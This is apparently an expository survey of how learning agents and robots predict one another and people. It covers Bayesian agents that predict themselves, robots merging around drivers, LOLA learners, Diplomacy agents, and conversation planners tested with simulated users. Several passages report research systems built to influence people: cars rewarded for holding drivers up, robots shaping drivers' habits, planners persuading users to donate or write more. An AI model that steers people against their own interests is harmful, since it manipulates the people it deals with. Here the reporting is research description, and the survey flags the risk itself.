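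Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over the oracle's class, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. This holds for any computable game, even if the agents don't initially know that other agents exist. The result does not mean that the agents learn how others would react to moves that nobody makes.

The standard doesn't make exploration safe either, because it compares an agent with the best it could still do from its present position. A robot that has broken something irreplaceable can therefore meet the standard by doing as well as possible afterwards. Leike also proved that the total losses from learning grow more slowly than time, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. PAL could recover from a slow trip to the coffee machine, but perhaps not from colliding with Dave to learn whether he minds.

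### Why an agent might predict itself

The agents described so far predict everyone except themselves. This follows the design of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable environment, favours simple ones and plans the best sequence of actions. AIXI treats its own future actions as choices and never predicts them.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. In some rooms, radiation corrupts its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to these rooms planning to behave properly, because it assumes that it will carry out its plans. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it doesn't carry out its plans in these rooms.

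Self-prediction can also replace computationally intensive planning. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed an agent called Self-AIXI in 2023. It considers each possible next action and assumes that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. At first it looks only one step ahead. Once the self-model has learned to predict the choices made this way, looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, and so on.

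This works only if the self-model has a grain of truth about the agent's own policy, which Catt et al. did not show. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. met this condition in 2025 by placing the agent's policy in a class that the agent can learn.

A second gap concerns actions that the agent has never tried. Wyeth illustrates it with an agent that could reach another island by jumping into the sea and swimming. The agent would swim if it jumped, but it thinks it might let itself sink. So it never jumps and never learns that it can trust itself. Catt and colleagues excluded such cases with a technical assumption that, in Wyeth's view, comes close to assuming the conclusion. Meulemans and colleagues found that the assumption fails for the broad, simplicity-based priors that theorists usually want. They showed that an agent can do without the assumption by planning further ahead as time goes on,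 but this gives up some of the savings.

### Agents inside their own world models

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine them. Each hypothesis of their "embedded Bayesian agent" is a universe, meaning a complete description of how the agent acts and how everything around it responds, including other agents. The agent repeats three steps:

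1. It chooses the action with the best expected consequences, given its beliefs about which universe it is in.
2. It observes what happens.
3. It updates its beliefs on both the observation and its own action.

Updating on its own action matters when an agent resembles others. Two AI systems may be alike because they come from the same base model or because they arrived separately at the same solution to a problem. Meulemans and colleagues call this functional similarity. For a given universe, they measure it by how much more probable the agent's policy and its environment are together than if they were independent. For example, if two policies each have a probability of 10% and the pair also has a probability of 10%, the pair is ten times as probable as it would be if the policies were independent, a similarity of about 3.3 bits.

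An agent that takes similarity into account can learn faster. In this example, the upper limit on its total prediction error falls from about 6.6 bits to 3.3, but sometimes it predicts only as well as an agent that ignores similarity. It may also learn more slowly if the others are less similar than it expected. Averaged over its own prior, however, it never does worse.

Similarity between agents also affects their decisions. Suppose two identical agents play one round of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each, mutual defection 1, defecting against a cooperator 3 and being exploited 0. Defecting earns one more whatever the other player does, so the agents defect and get 1 each if they reason causally, but cooperate and get 2 each if they reason evidentially.

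An evidential reasoner may cooperate without being certain that it faces a copy. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the other player is a copy, and a 40% chance that the other player decides independently and cooperates half the time. If the reasoner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, then cooperating implies an 80% chance that the other player cooperates too, for an expected payoff of 1.6. Defecting implies a 20% chance that the other player cooperates, for an expected payoff of 1.4. With these payoffs, an evidential reasoner cooperates whenever it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy, however often independent players cooperate.

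Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly because it allows this cooperation, and partly because today's AI models learn to predict which events follow others rather than what effects an intervention would have.

### Learning that the other player is a twin

Two identical agents can also discover their similarity by playing. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, both agents care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear punishment. Each thinks there is some chance that the other is a copy and that, if not, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. They break ties in the same way, so they always make the same move.

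Suppose the initial probability of a copy is 20%. Suppose also that, against a player who keeps defecting, 10% of policies defect forever, while half of the others still defecting start cooperating in each round. The agents begin by defecting. Each round in which both defect raises the probability of a copy, first to 31%, then to 43% and 54%. A copy is then more likely than not, so both cooperate from the fourth round on. If the initial probability had been below about 9%, they would have defected forever.

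Meulemans and colleagues argue that the probability that the two agents are identical should start high under a prior that favours simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as much information to describe as one with two different agents.

Wyeth considers the difference between joint and separate beliefs less important. If the agent has a reflective oracle, the probabilities the two approaches give any sequence of events differ by at most a constant factor. In his view, combining the beliefs mainly changes the agent's initial bias. But in the example above, an initial bias of 20% rather than 5% makes the difference between lasting cooperation and lasting defection.

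### Equilibria that rest on untested beliefs

Two cooperating twins are not in a Nash equilibrium, because each could gain by defecting while the other's policy stayed the same. Meulemans and colleagues describe them as being in a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choice is correlated with the others', and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Each twin believes that the other cooperates if and only if it does. Both always cooperate, so nothing contradicts this belief.

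In repeated games, embedded agents approach such an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth and rule nothing out completely. If they believe their policies are independent of other agents' policies, they approach a Nash equilibrium instead, as in Kalai and Lehrer's result.

In more general settings, where agents must also learn the rewards and may not see everything, the concept rules out almost nothing. Meulemans and colleagues proved that for any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make it a subjective embedded equilibrium. PAL could always take the longest route to the coffee machine because it believed that every other route led to disaster. The same is true if the agents reason causally. An agent could even cooperate with its twin because it wrongly believed that its own cooperation caused the other's. We can therefore infer little about how well either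 of two agents is doing from evidence that they have settled into such an equilibrium.

### What PAL could learn about Dave

These results can apply to Dave even if he is not a Bayesian. He is in the class if a program that can toss coins could reproduce his behaviour. PAL's predictions of what he will do next would then become accurate, even as he changed his mind about PAL.

Dave and PAL need not reach an equilibrium, though. Kalai and Lehrer's result also requires Dave to play best responses to beliefs with a grain of truth, and the proof that this is possible relies on all the players having the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify that assumption for people, although they speculate that people from the same culture might share something similar. They also see no convincing reason for a Bayesian to play an equilibrium strategy from the start. Someone who notices that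 an opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually chooses rock will choose paper, rather than randomise as the equilibrium requires.

The theorems about equilibrium don't establish how long learning takes. The limit on total error is more informative, but for a person it could be enormous. Suppose the shortest program that behaves like Dave is a billion bits long and never randomises, and PAL's prior for a program halves with every bit of its length. PAL could then be surprised a billion times, in the same sense that Alice could be surprised ten times, which would take more than 31 years at one surprise per second. The limit also doesn't determine when the surprises will come. A prior based on how people usually behave would do much better, but the theory doesn't include one.

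PAL could not compute any of this exactly, so a practical version would have to consider a far smaller class of models. That class would almost certainly not include Dave, and the guarantees would then no longer apply.

Even an ideal PAL would learn only about situations that occur. If it always took route A, it could learn to predict Dave perfectly there and still be wrong about route B. Planners use rollouts largely to evaluate actions they have not taken, and the convergence theorems don't guarantee accurate predictions for those actions. Thompson sampling helps by making PAL try more of them, though some may harm Dave.

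### Is PAL's choice evidence about Dave's?

Because PAL and Dave are not twins, if they play the Prisoner's Dilemma above, PAL should treat its choice as evidence about Dave's only to the extent that it is. Let a be the probability that Dave cooperates if PAL does, and b the probability that he cooperates if PAL defects. PAL's expected payoff is 2a if it cooperates and 1 + 2b if it defects, so it should cooperate only if a − b is greater than 1/2. Its choice would have to change the probability it assigns to Dave cooperating by more than 50 percentage points, which is implausible for a robot and a person who reason differently.

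A weaker link can matter when cooperation has more to gain. If mutual cooperation were worth 100 and defecting against a cooperator 101, with the other payoffs unchanged, a shift of just over one percentage point would be enough to favor cooperation. PAL's designers would then need to know whether a link that weak exists.

Meulemans and colleagues trace these links to shared causes. For instance, PAL may have learned from human behaviour and so picked up habits that Dave also has. But PAL's choice is evidence about Dave's only while PAL is uncertain about the shared cause. If PAL has already watched Dave make the same decision a hundred times, it learns very little more about him from its own choice.

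The link is also hard to test. One round in which they act differently shows that Dave is not an exact copy of PAL, but it does not rule out a partial resemblance. If PAL chose its actions by coin toss and checked whether Dave's choices tended to match, it would learn only whether its actions influence Dave, because the coin is not something they have in common. To detect a resemblance, PAL would have to compare decisions that both of them made by their ordinary reasoning, and then rule out that they were just responding to the same circumstances.

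The case for evidential reasoning is much stronger between Dave and an accurate copy of him with the same evidence than between PAL and Dave. PAL therefore has more reason to consider how Dave thinks about his copy than to treat its own choices as evidence about him.

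## How do robots and game-playing programs cut the regress short?

A robot in a corridor may have half a second to choose its next move, so it can't consult a reflective oracle or learn over endless rounds. Its designers have to cut the regress short by assuming something about the person. The assumption is usually slightly false, and which one they choose can determine what the robot does.

Suppose PAL is driving a car in a lane that is about to end, and Dave is driving slightly behind it in the next lane. PAL can merge ahead of Dave or wait until he has passed. Dave can slow down or keep going. The table shows how many seconds each loses, with an emergency stop counted as a long delay.

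| | Dave slows down | Dave keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| PAL merges | PAL 0, Dave 2 | PAL 20, Dave 10 |
| PAL waits | PAL 7, Dave 3 | PAL 5, Dave 0 |

Things go smoothly if PAL merges and Dave slows down, or if PAL waits and Dave keeps going. Otherwise they brake hard or both hesitate.

### Treating Dave as a moving obstacle

The simplest planner forecasts Dave's path without considering its own. Drivers recorded on an open road mostly keep going, so PAL predicts that Dave will too and waits 5 seconds. But if a long line of cars is following Dave and PAL makes the same forecast about each, it will never merge. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes cars with this kind of planner that cannot get onto a highway or away from a four-way stop. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem.

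Planning for the worst case makes a robot more likely to freeze. Kedia, Dan and Choudhury (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning*, give the example of a car beside a cyclist. If the car plans only for the cyclist's most likely motion, which is to stay in his lane, it leaves no room for a swerve, but if it plans for his worst possible motion, it stays behind him indefinitely. They trained a forecaster to look for motions that the planner would handle badly, while penalising it for straying far from recorded human behaviour.

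A robot can ignore its own influence on others with little harm when they barely react to it. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018), a small wheeled robot had to get down a corridor past five others, which drove straight ahead and turned away from anything close. The robot knew their control program and could run a simulation about 600 times faster than real time, so twice a second it simulated its possible moves and chose the best safe one. Over 54 runs with real robots, it spent 2% of its time dangerously close to another robot, compared with 25% for a robot that only reacted to its sensors. The trip took 32 seconds instead of 20.

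### Treating Dave as part of the plan

When a planner and a person share a goal, the planner can make the opposite simplification. It works out the best joint plan, carries out its own half and assumes the person will carry out the other half, even though nobody has told them what it is.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how well this works. On a screen, a participant and a robot had to visit five or six targets as quickly as possible. Either could deal with some of the targets alone, while others needed both of them at once. Each participant played 15 layouts with each of three robots, making 45 trials:

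- The fixed robot made one joint plan at the start and changed it only if it became impossible.
- The reactive robot made a new joint plan each time the person reached a target.
- The predictive robot made a new plan as soon as it could tell which target the person was heading for.

For half the participants, the predictive robot learned the person's choice as soon as he clicked on a target. For the other half, it had to infer the choice from his movements, and it sometimes guessed wrong. These mistakes slowed the team and lowered the robot's ratings, but in both groups the team still finished significantly faster with the predictive robot, and the robot did more of the work. Dragan, who worked on the study, reports that it had 234 participants and that the reactive robot also did significantly better than the fixed one.

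All three robots falsely assumed that the person would follow the best joint plan from then on. They differed in how soon they noticed that he had not. Frequent replanning can therefore make up for a poor model of a person if mistakes do little harm. A wrong guess in this game wasted a few seconds, but PAL may not get a second attempt at a merge.

### Letting the robot lead

Dave does not share PAL's goal, so their merge is a game between two players. Dragan argues against solving the full game because it takes too much computation, it usually has several equilibria, and people don't make everyday decisions by solving games. She describes an alternative in which the robot assumes that the person will take its plan as given and choose the best response. The robot predicts this response for each plan it could adopt, picks the plan that turns out best for itself, carries out the first step and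 plans again. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, with the robot as leader and the person as follower.

Real drivers do not always choose the best response, so a common version makes the follower noisily rational. If PAL's plan is p, the probability that Dave does a is

P(a | p) = e^(βR(a, p)) / Σ e^(βR(a′, p)),

where R(a, p) is Dave's reward and the sum runs over everything he could do. In the merging case, his reward is minus the number of seconds he loses. The number β measures how reliably he does what is best for him. If β is 0, he chooses at random, and as β grows he becomes a perfect optimiser.

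With β at 0.5, Dave slows down 98% of the time if PAL merges. PAL then loses 0.4 seconds on average by merging and 5.4 by waiting, so it merges. With β at 0.1, Dave slows down only 69% of the time. PAL now loses 6.2 seconds on average by merging and 5.9 by waiting, so it waits. A planner that misjudges β can therefore choose the wrong plan even if it is right about what the driver wants. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) describes a similar danger when a car assumes that everyone has an average tolerance for risk. The car gets too close to an aggressive driver, while it and a cautious driver may each wait for the other to move.

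In a driving simulator, Dragan's group compared a leading car with one that treated people as obstacles, and the leading car met its designers' objectives significantly better. It sometimes merged in front of people, relying on them to slow down. At an intersection where it was better for the person to go first, it backed up, which people could read as an invitation to go, although nobody had programmed it to signal this way.

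A car that leads can also force other drivers to give way. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), a selfish car merges into a small gap and makes the driver behind it brake, while the most courteous one leaves enough room for him to keep his speed. The cars differ in how much weight the planner gives to the driver's inconvenience. With β at 0.5, PAL would choose to wait only if it valued each second of Dave's time at more than three seconds of its own.

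### What the follower model leaves out

In the model, Dave responds to PAL's whole plan, although he can see only what PAL has done so far and has to guess the rest. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave*, showed 22 participants short stretches of a robot's movement on a highway and on an obstacle course, and asked them to predict its next three actions. A model that first sorted the movement into one of a few patterns, such as "merging left", matched their answers better than a model that used a continuous range of behaviour. So Dave may well recognise that PAL is merging but not predict how sharply.

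A driver's response can also depend on what kind of car he thinks he is facing. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a simulator accelerated and braked significantly differently around cars that yielded, cars that did not and cars that responded to them. A formula fitted to drivers' reactions to one kind of car may not describe how they react to another.

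The modelled follower also never learns. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), 63 people drove a simulated car online, with 36 trials in all across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. They shared the road with a car that planned as a leader and earned reward for holding them up without crashing. The participants had practised on empty roads until they reached expert scores, so later changes in their driving were unlikely to come from learning the controls. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods influenced people in the first few encounters, but that participants then learned to avoid or ignore the robot. For example, a driver who has given way several times may speed up the next time he sees the car edging over.

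Sagheb and colleagues address this by treating the person's strategy as hidden and changing in response to the robot's actions. The robot then chooses actions partly for their effect on how the person will behave next time. In studies with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving beside an automated car, over more than 25 encounters, this method maintained the robot's influence better than earlier ones. It also gives the robot a reason to shape people's habits, which may not be in their interest.

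### Letting Dave lead

Some drivers act as leaders and expect the other car to adapt to them. If Dave is one of them, he works out PAL's best response to each of his options. PAL would wait if Dave kept going and merge if he slowed down, so Dave would lose no time by keeping going and 2 seconds by slowing down. In the formula, PAL's best response to Dave's action a replaces p. With β at 0.5, Dave keeps going 73% of the time, whatever PAL is actually planning.

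In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (2021), Tian, Sun and colleagues had a robot infer both the person's role and his β from his movements. In the merging case, PAL should merge if it is more than about 64% sure that Dave is a follower. Suppose PAL starts out 80% sure and begins to move across, but Dave does not slow down. By Bayes' rule, its confidence drops to 9%, and it should pull back.

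Dave might also be distracted, in which case neither role describes him. He would then do things that are improbable under both versions of the formula, and the robot would lower its estimate of β until it treated almost any action as plausible. Tian and colleagues used this method in a safety monitor that takes over the steering when a collision might become unavoidable. A traditional monitor guards against everything the other driver could physically do. Theirs ignores actions that are very unlikely under the current estimates, so it is less restrictive around predictable drivers and goes back to guarding against everything when the model fails.

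The researchers tested it in simulation, with 20 encounters for each kind of driver. At a roundabout with rational drivers, the rate at which the monitor overrode the planner fell from 23.3 to 4.7, and the robot achieved 28% more of its objective. With distracted drivers, who held their speed and direction, the rate hardly changed, from 42.1 to 41.7. Neither case had any collisions. When the researchers removed the robot's ability to doubt its model, it collided with distracted drivers in 25% of encounters. When they kept the doubt but assumed that drivers ignored the robot, it never collided, but the monitor intervened about as often as the traditional one, because drivers' cooperation counted as evidence that the model was wrong.

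The planner in these tests still assumed that every driver was a follower. Tian and colleagues left this error in deliberately, because no planner will be perfect and the monitor has to work despite the planner's mistakes. When they also replayed 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, their monitor raised fewer alarms than the traditional one but still flagged some safe driving.

### Roles that change during the encounter

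Two drivers may not settle who goes first until they approach each other. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) simulates an automated car and a human driver reaching an intersection at about the same time. The simulated driver watches the car, estimates whether it is leading or following, and may switch to the opposite role. The car's planning accounts for this, so it can choose movements that will persuade the driver to give way.

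They ran each version 1,000 times. When the driver started as a leader and the car used a simpler model, without planning to change his mind, he always went first. When the car planned to persuade him and knew how willing he was to switch, it went first in 88% of runs. It went first in 78% when it assumed he was certain to switch at each opportunity but the true probability was 30%.

Underestimating his willingness to switch mattered much more. When he was certain to switch, the car went first in 79% of runs if it put the probability at 98%, but never if it put it at 95%. The planner rejected any plan with more than a 2% predicted chance of coming dangerously close, and a 5% chance that he would hold his course exceeded that limit. No run broke the safety rule, but every driver in the study matched the model in everything except his willingness to switch.

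The approach has its own inconsistency, because each time the car replans, it assumes that the driver has no idea whether the car is leading or following, even if he has been watching it for several seconds.

### Solving for an equilibrium

A planner can avoid assigning roles by looking for a Nash equilibrium. The merging case has three: PAL merges and Dave slows down, PAL waits and Dave keeps going, or both randomise, with PAL merging 27% of the time and Dave slowing down 68% of the time. If PAL follows the first equilibrium and Dave the second, PAL merges while Dave keeps going and they have to brake hard, even though each is following an equilibrium strategy.

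*A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play* (Bansal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that infers which equilibrium its partner is playing. Two simulated arms shared a table, and each had to move its own block without hitting the other. The robot generated eight possible movements for each arm, found the equilibria and discarded any that were worse for both arms than another equilibrium. It chose among the rest based on the social norm that whoever can finish soonest should go first, and on its estimate of whether its partner tended to claim priority. With simulated partners, this robot caused fewer than half as many near-collisions as the best alternative and finished sooner.

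The result did not carry over to people. In a pilot study, six participants controlled one arm with a gamepad, for six trials with each of three robots. The robot that inferred equilibria triggered more safety stops than either of the others, including a selfish one that always expected the person to give way. Near-collisions with the selfish robot became rarer as people learned to wait for it, while those with the robot that inferred equilibria rose at first and then levelled off. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found it harder to adapt to a robot whose behaviour kept changing. The study was too small for significance tests, and the robot could also act faster than the people. It still suggests that tests with simulated partners can mislead, because the simulated partners, unlike the people, did not learn to predict the robot.

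*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses an equilibrium differently. Following the regress through would take too much computation when the robot and the person can both move in any direction, so the model assumes that the person pictures both of them moving as they would in an equilibrium, given his beliefs about each one's top speed and preferred distance. The robot solves this imagined game to predict his movement, then plans its own with separate software. It compares both imagined paths with the actual ones and adjusts its estimate of his beliefs.

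This breaks the loop because Dave's model of PAL no longer has to match the real PAL. It also allows Dave to be wrong about PAL, which an ordinary equilibrium does not. The drawback is that PAL assumes Dave can solve a game, even if he solves it from mistaken beliefs.

In a simulation, a robot met a person at a narrow doorway, and the person was cautious at first, then cooperative and finally aggressive. A robot using a standard model, in which people are drawn to their goals and repelled by obstacles, had collisions in 7 of 15 rounds. With the adaptive model, the robot waited when it needed to. Ten real people then went through a doorway with the robot 20 times each, without a collision. One always went first after the fifth round, while another went first for a while and later began to give way. The robot became quicker while a participant behaved consistently. The trials with real people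 included no rival model, so they do not show how much of the safety came from the adaptive model and how much from the participants.

### Stopping at a fixed depth

A level-k model stops after a chosen number of steps. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule without thinking about anyone else. A level-1 agent plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 agent to level 1, and so on. He and colleagues mention earlier work that assigned different levels to drivers.

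Economists developed these models to explain experiments such as the guessing game, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player picks 33, and a level-2 player, expecting 33, picks 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. When Rosemarie Nagel ran the game in the 1990s, many first guesses fell near 33 and 22, and hardly anyone chose 0. A shallow model may therefore predict people better than an equilibrium does in a first encounter.

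In the merging case, let level 0 mean holding one's course, so that PAL merges and Dave keeps going. The higher levels follow from the table of losses:

| Level | PAL | Dave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merges | Keeps going |
| 1 | Waits | Slows down |
| 2 | Merges | Keeps going |
| 3 | Waits | Slows down |

If PAL and Dave are both at level 1, they both hesitate, and if both are at level 2, they brake hard. They pass smoothly only when one is at an odd level and the other at an even one, so a level-3 PAL does no better against a level-1 Dave than a level-1 PAL would. Thinking further ahead therefore doesn't help PAL unless it also knows how far ahead Dave thinks.

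An interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005, lets a planner be uncertain about this. In a POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, the agent cannot see everything, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world. In the interactive version, a state also includes a model of the other agent, with its beliefs, preferences and models of others. To predict Dave, PAL solves his planning problem under each model it considers possible and averages the results. After each step, PAL updates its beliefs about the road and about what Dave has seen and now believes.

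The nesting ends in an ordinary planner that treats everyone else as noise. The number of planning problems still grows quickly. If each agent considers ten models of the other, three levels of nesting contain 1,000 planning problems at the bottom. Each agent also still assumes it is thinking further ahead than the other.

### Two robots in a corridor

After the corridor experiment with one predicting robot, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his students tried it with two. *The pedestrian experiment* (Robohub, 2018) describes two simulated robots approaching each other like pedestrians on a pavement, each using an internal simulator to compare its next possible moves. They usually passed without trouble, but in between one in ten and one in five trials, both turned to the same side, both corrected, and they blocked each other again. In one trial this continued until each robot's fifth turn.

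The 2018 paper on the one-robot experiment had predicted this. Its simulator assumed, roughly, that other robots would keep moving as they were, so two robots that both used it would alternate between dodging and heading for their goals. In the previous example's terms, both are at level 1. Each robot's forecast would be right if the other were not forecasting too, but each acts on its own forecast, which makes the other's wrong.

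To fix this, the robots need some difference between them. More accurate physics would not help, because the error concerns how the other robot decides. Giving both robots the same deeper model would not help either, because two level-2 robots also make matching mistakes. Suppose instead that two blocked robots each switch sides independently with probability s. They get past each other only if exactly one switches, which has probability 2s(1 − s). If both always switch, they never get past. If each switches 90% of the time, their chance on each attempt is 18%, and if each switches half the time, it is 50%.

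Winfield did not know what ended the dances in his trials. The earlier paper had suggested that noise would break the symmetry. He thought randomness in the robots' starting directions almost certainly explained why only some trials produced a dance. A convention of keeping right would prevent dances more reliably.

### The same fault in learning algorithms

Programs that learn by playing each other can make the same mistake about each other's learning. A naive learner adjusts its strategy to reduce its losses as if the other player's strategy were fixed. In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed "learning with opponent-learning awareness", or LOLA, in which a learner looks one step ahead. Before adjusting, it works out how the other player is about to adjust and how its own choice would affect that. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two naive learners typically ended up defecting, while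 two LOLA learners often learned tit-for-tat and cooperated.

But LOLA assumes that the other player is a naive learner, so when two LOLA learners meet, both are wrong. Suppose two farmers share a well. Each gains 2 for every unit of water he draws and loses the square of the total drawn. If they draw x and y, the first farmer's net loss is (x + y)² − 2x. Two naive learners settle on a total of 1 and break even, though both would do better if they drew half as much.

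A LOLA farmer draws more because he expects a naive neighbour to respond by cutting back. His neighbour reasons the same way, and each waits for the other to cut back. If each anticipates a learning step of size 0.1, their total draw rises to 1.31 and each loses 0.41. Alistair Letcher and colleagues used a game with these payoffs in 2019 to show that LOLA can leave both players worse off than naive learning.

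One could give each farmer a model of a LOLA neighbour, then a model of a neighbour with that model, and so on. The totals go from 1.31 to 1.12, then 1.19, and approach 1.17, where each farmer correctly forecasts the other's adjustment. In other games the sequence may never settle. COLA ("consistent LOLA"), introduced by Timon Willi and colleagues in 2022, therefore looks for the fixed point directly. It trains two neural networks to propose adjustments and penalises any difference between each network's proposal and the one it should make given the other's.

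Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption drove players away from outcomes where naive learners would settle. Willi and colleagues proved that consistency alone does not prevent this. Even with correct forecasts, for example, the farmers draw 1.17 units and lose 0.20 each. Each still gains by pushing the other to cut back, and now correctly predicts how far the other will go. In the tests, however, COLA found cooperative outcomes in several games and settled under a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues described in 2025 instead include their own learning in what they predict.

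### Staying close to recorded human play

A program that learns only by playing copies of itself can become very good at a game and still be a poor partner for people, because it learns the copies' conventions. This matters in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time. In 2021, researchers at Facebook trained an agent from scratch that beat strong human players in a two-player version, but it did badly in the seven-player game against agents trained on human games.

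The group's next approach was to anchor planning to records of human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a person would choose the move a, according to a model trained on recorded games, and let Q(a) be the move's expected value given what the others are likely to do. The planner assumes that each player chooses a with a probability proportional to

τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ).

The larger λ is, the more closely players stick to the human records instead of playing whatever is best. If people had no habits, so that τ was the same for every move, this would be the noisily rational formula with β equal to 1/λ. The program calculates these probabilities for all the players together, over many rounds, so that each player's values depend on the others' probable moves.

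The anchor can settle which equilibrium to expect. In the earlier hallway example, keeping left and keeping right were equally good. Suppose that passing is worth 1 to each pedestrian and that recorded pedestrians keep right 90% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the only consistent forecast is that each keeps right 98% of the time. With λ at 0.1, the records carry so little weight that a forecast of both keeping left is consistent too.

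In 2022, two agents trained in this way played alongside 62 people in a 200-game tournament of Diplomacy without negotiation. Both averaged a higher score than every person who played more than two games. So a planner can do very well against people without solving the regress exactly, if it knows roughly how they play.

This approach wrongly assumes that people will keep playing much as they did in the recorded games, which had no such agent. In Sagheb and colleagues' study, drivers changed their habits within a few dozen encounters with a robot. There are also no records of thousands of earlier games for most of what PAL might try to do with Dave.

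## How well does planning work when language models play the people?

Language models can make predictions when there are no records to learn from. They are trained on a great deal of human writing, so a planner can describe Dave and the situation to one and ask it to answer as he would. Developers use models in this role, called user simulators, to plan conversations and to train and test assistants.

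### Searching through a conversation

Suppose PAL wants Dave to descale the coffee machine. It could explain that his coffee will taste better, or ask what is putting him off. Either opening could lead to a huge number of conversations, so PAL can't simulate them all. Monte Carlo tree search spends most of its effort on the branches that look promising. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Broaden Your Scope! Efficient Multi-Turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space*, describe how it works for conversations. Each point in the tree is a conversation so far, ending with something Dave has said, and each branch is a reply that PAL could give. The planner repeats four steps:

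1. Start from the present conversation and keep following the highest-scoring branch until there is a reply it has not yet tried.
2. Try that reply, let the user simulator answer, and add the longer conversation to the tree.
3. Continue to a fixed length, choosing PAL's replies at random while the simulator answers them. Score the result, for example 1 if Dave agrees and 0 if he does not.
4. Pass the score back up the tree, updating the average result of every reply that led there.

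In the first step, the score of reply a in conversation s is

Q(s, a) + λ√(log N(s) / N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the reply's average result so far, N(s) is how many times the search has visited the conversation, and N(s, a) is how many times it has tried the reply there. The second term is larger for replies the search has tried less often, and λ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose that after ten rollouts, explaining has worked four times out of seven and asking has worked once out of three. With λ at 1, explaining scores 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14 and asking scores 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21, so PAL tries asking next, even though asking has the lower average. If the simulated Dave agrees this time, the average for asking rises from one-third to one-half. When time runs out, PAL uses the opening with the highest average, then searches again after the real Dave answers.

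The main drawback is speed, because a language model takes a few seconds to simulate each exchange. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed 740 seconds per turn to plan reasonably well. Their own system, SCOPE, doesn't use a language model during the search. It represents the meaning of a conversation as a list of numbers. Small neural networks, trained on recorded chats between people and chatbots, predict how each reply and answer will change those numbers. With one second of planning per turn, SCOPE got better results than ordinary tree search with about 70 seconds.

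Chen and colleagues tested whether SCOPE could avoid harmful content and get users to write more, which they took as a sign of engagement. Over five turns, the simulated users wrote about 150 more tokens (words or parts of words) with SCOPE.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models*, instead search by giving a weight to each type of move, such as comforting the user or making a suggestion. Their planner simulates whole conversations, choosing moves with higher weights more often, and then increases the weights of the moves in the best conversation so far. A second level of search repeats this procedure and learns from the best conversations it finds.

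In tests of emotional support, language tutoring and haggling, this planner reached its goal every time. In a fourth test, the assistant tried to persuade users to donate to charity, and ChatGPT judged which replies were more persuasive. ChatGPT preferred the planner's replies to its own unplanned ones 69% of the time with one level of search, which took 239 seconds, and 77% of the time with two levels, which took 1,039 seconds. It preferred the replies of GDP-Zero, an earlier tree-search planner, 59% of the time, and GDP-Zero took 636 seconds.

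*Simulating Before Planning* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that results depend heavily on the type of user. One existing planner persuaded 78% of compassionate simulated users to donate but only 38% of those whose persona was to reject requests. The paper's system therefore estimates the user's persona from the conversation, predicts how such a person would react to each strategy, and uses a trained network to choose one. With this system, the assistant succeeded in 59.8% of charity conversations, up from 44.5% without planning, and in 83.2% of emotional support conversations, up from 64.0%.

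### Who plays the user in the test?

In all three studies, a language model also played the user when the researchers tested the planner. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of model for the assistant and the user, both in planning and in the test. He, Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to play users in both training and the test, and another language model judged whether the conversation had succeeded. In these two studies, people compared samples of the results but did not talk to the planner. SCOPE's predictions came from chats with real people, but a language model played the users who wrote 150 more tokens.

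In the tutoring test, the assistant had to teach a student, played by a language model, to translate a sentence into Italian. Because language models translate well, Wang and colleagues instructed the model to forget the correct translation temporarily. With two levels of search, the assistant succeeded in every case, after an average of 1.03 turns. It is hard to tell how much of this success came from teaching, because the model already knew Italian.

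He, Liao and colleagues asked people to check whether the simulated users matched their personas, and they matched in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the trait. This shows that the model can follow a description of a person, but not that real people who fit the description would react the same way.

### What the simulated user does not know

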